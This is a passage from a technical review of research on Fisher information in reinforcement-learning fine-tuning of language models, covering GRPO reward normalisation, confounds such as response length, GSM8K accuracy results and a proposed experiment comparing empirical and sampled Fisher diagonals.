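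The paper notes that the Fisher is related but not identical to the Hessian in its theorem, and that it uses the Fisher because it takes little compute to estimate at scale. In the yes/no model, the Fisher equals the reward variance, so the two would correlate perfectly, but the reward's second derivative is zero at $p = 0.5$, where both are largest. A positive correlation between the Fisher and the reward variance therefore does not imply a similar correlation between the reward's curvature and its variance.

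Response length could also contribute. The Fisher of a response is a sum over its tokens, so prompts with longer responses tend to have larger values. If the model also writes more on questions it only sometimes gets right, length alone would produce a positive correlation. Dividing by the number of tokens or comparing prompts with responses of similar length would help rule this out.

The training results support the normalisation more directly than the curvature explanation, because reweighting prompts can also improve accuracy for other reasons, such as giving more weight to rare successes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation gave a final accuracy of 87.1 percent on the harder part of GSM8K, against 84.2 percent without division. With a seven-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68 percent of its training problems, the two were almost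 equal, at 85.9 and 86.1 percent. The paper attributes this to the small number of unsolved problems and their similar difficulty.

### Observed and sampled responses on the same model

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng compared Fisher-based parameter selection with random selection, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* compared its Fisher estimate with reward variance. Neither study measured the same model with both observed and sampled responses. Their results support using the sampled Fisher for certain purposes, but do not show whether an empirical Fisher from reference solutions would have selected the same parameters or ranked the prompts in the same order.

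A direct test could use Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng's model and their 800 prompts. It would compute one diagonal from reference solutions and two from independent sets of sampled responses, then rank the parameters by each. The overlap between the two sampled rankings would show how much disagreement noise alone produces, and any further disagreement with the reference ranking would come from the change of responses. A fourth diagonal, computed from next tokens sampled along the reference solutions, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the preceding text. Training only the parameters that each diagonal ranks highest, with the learning rate tuned separately for each diagonal, would show whether the differences affect learning.
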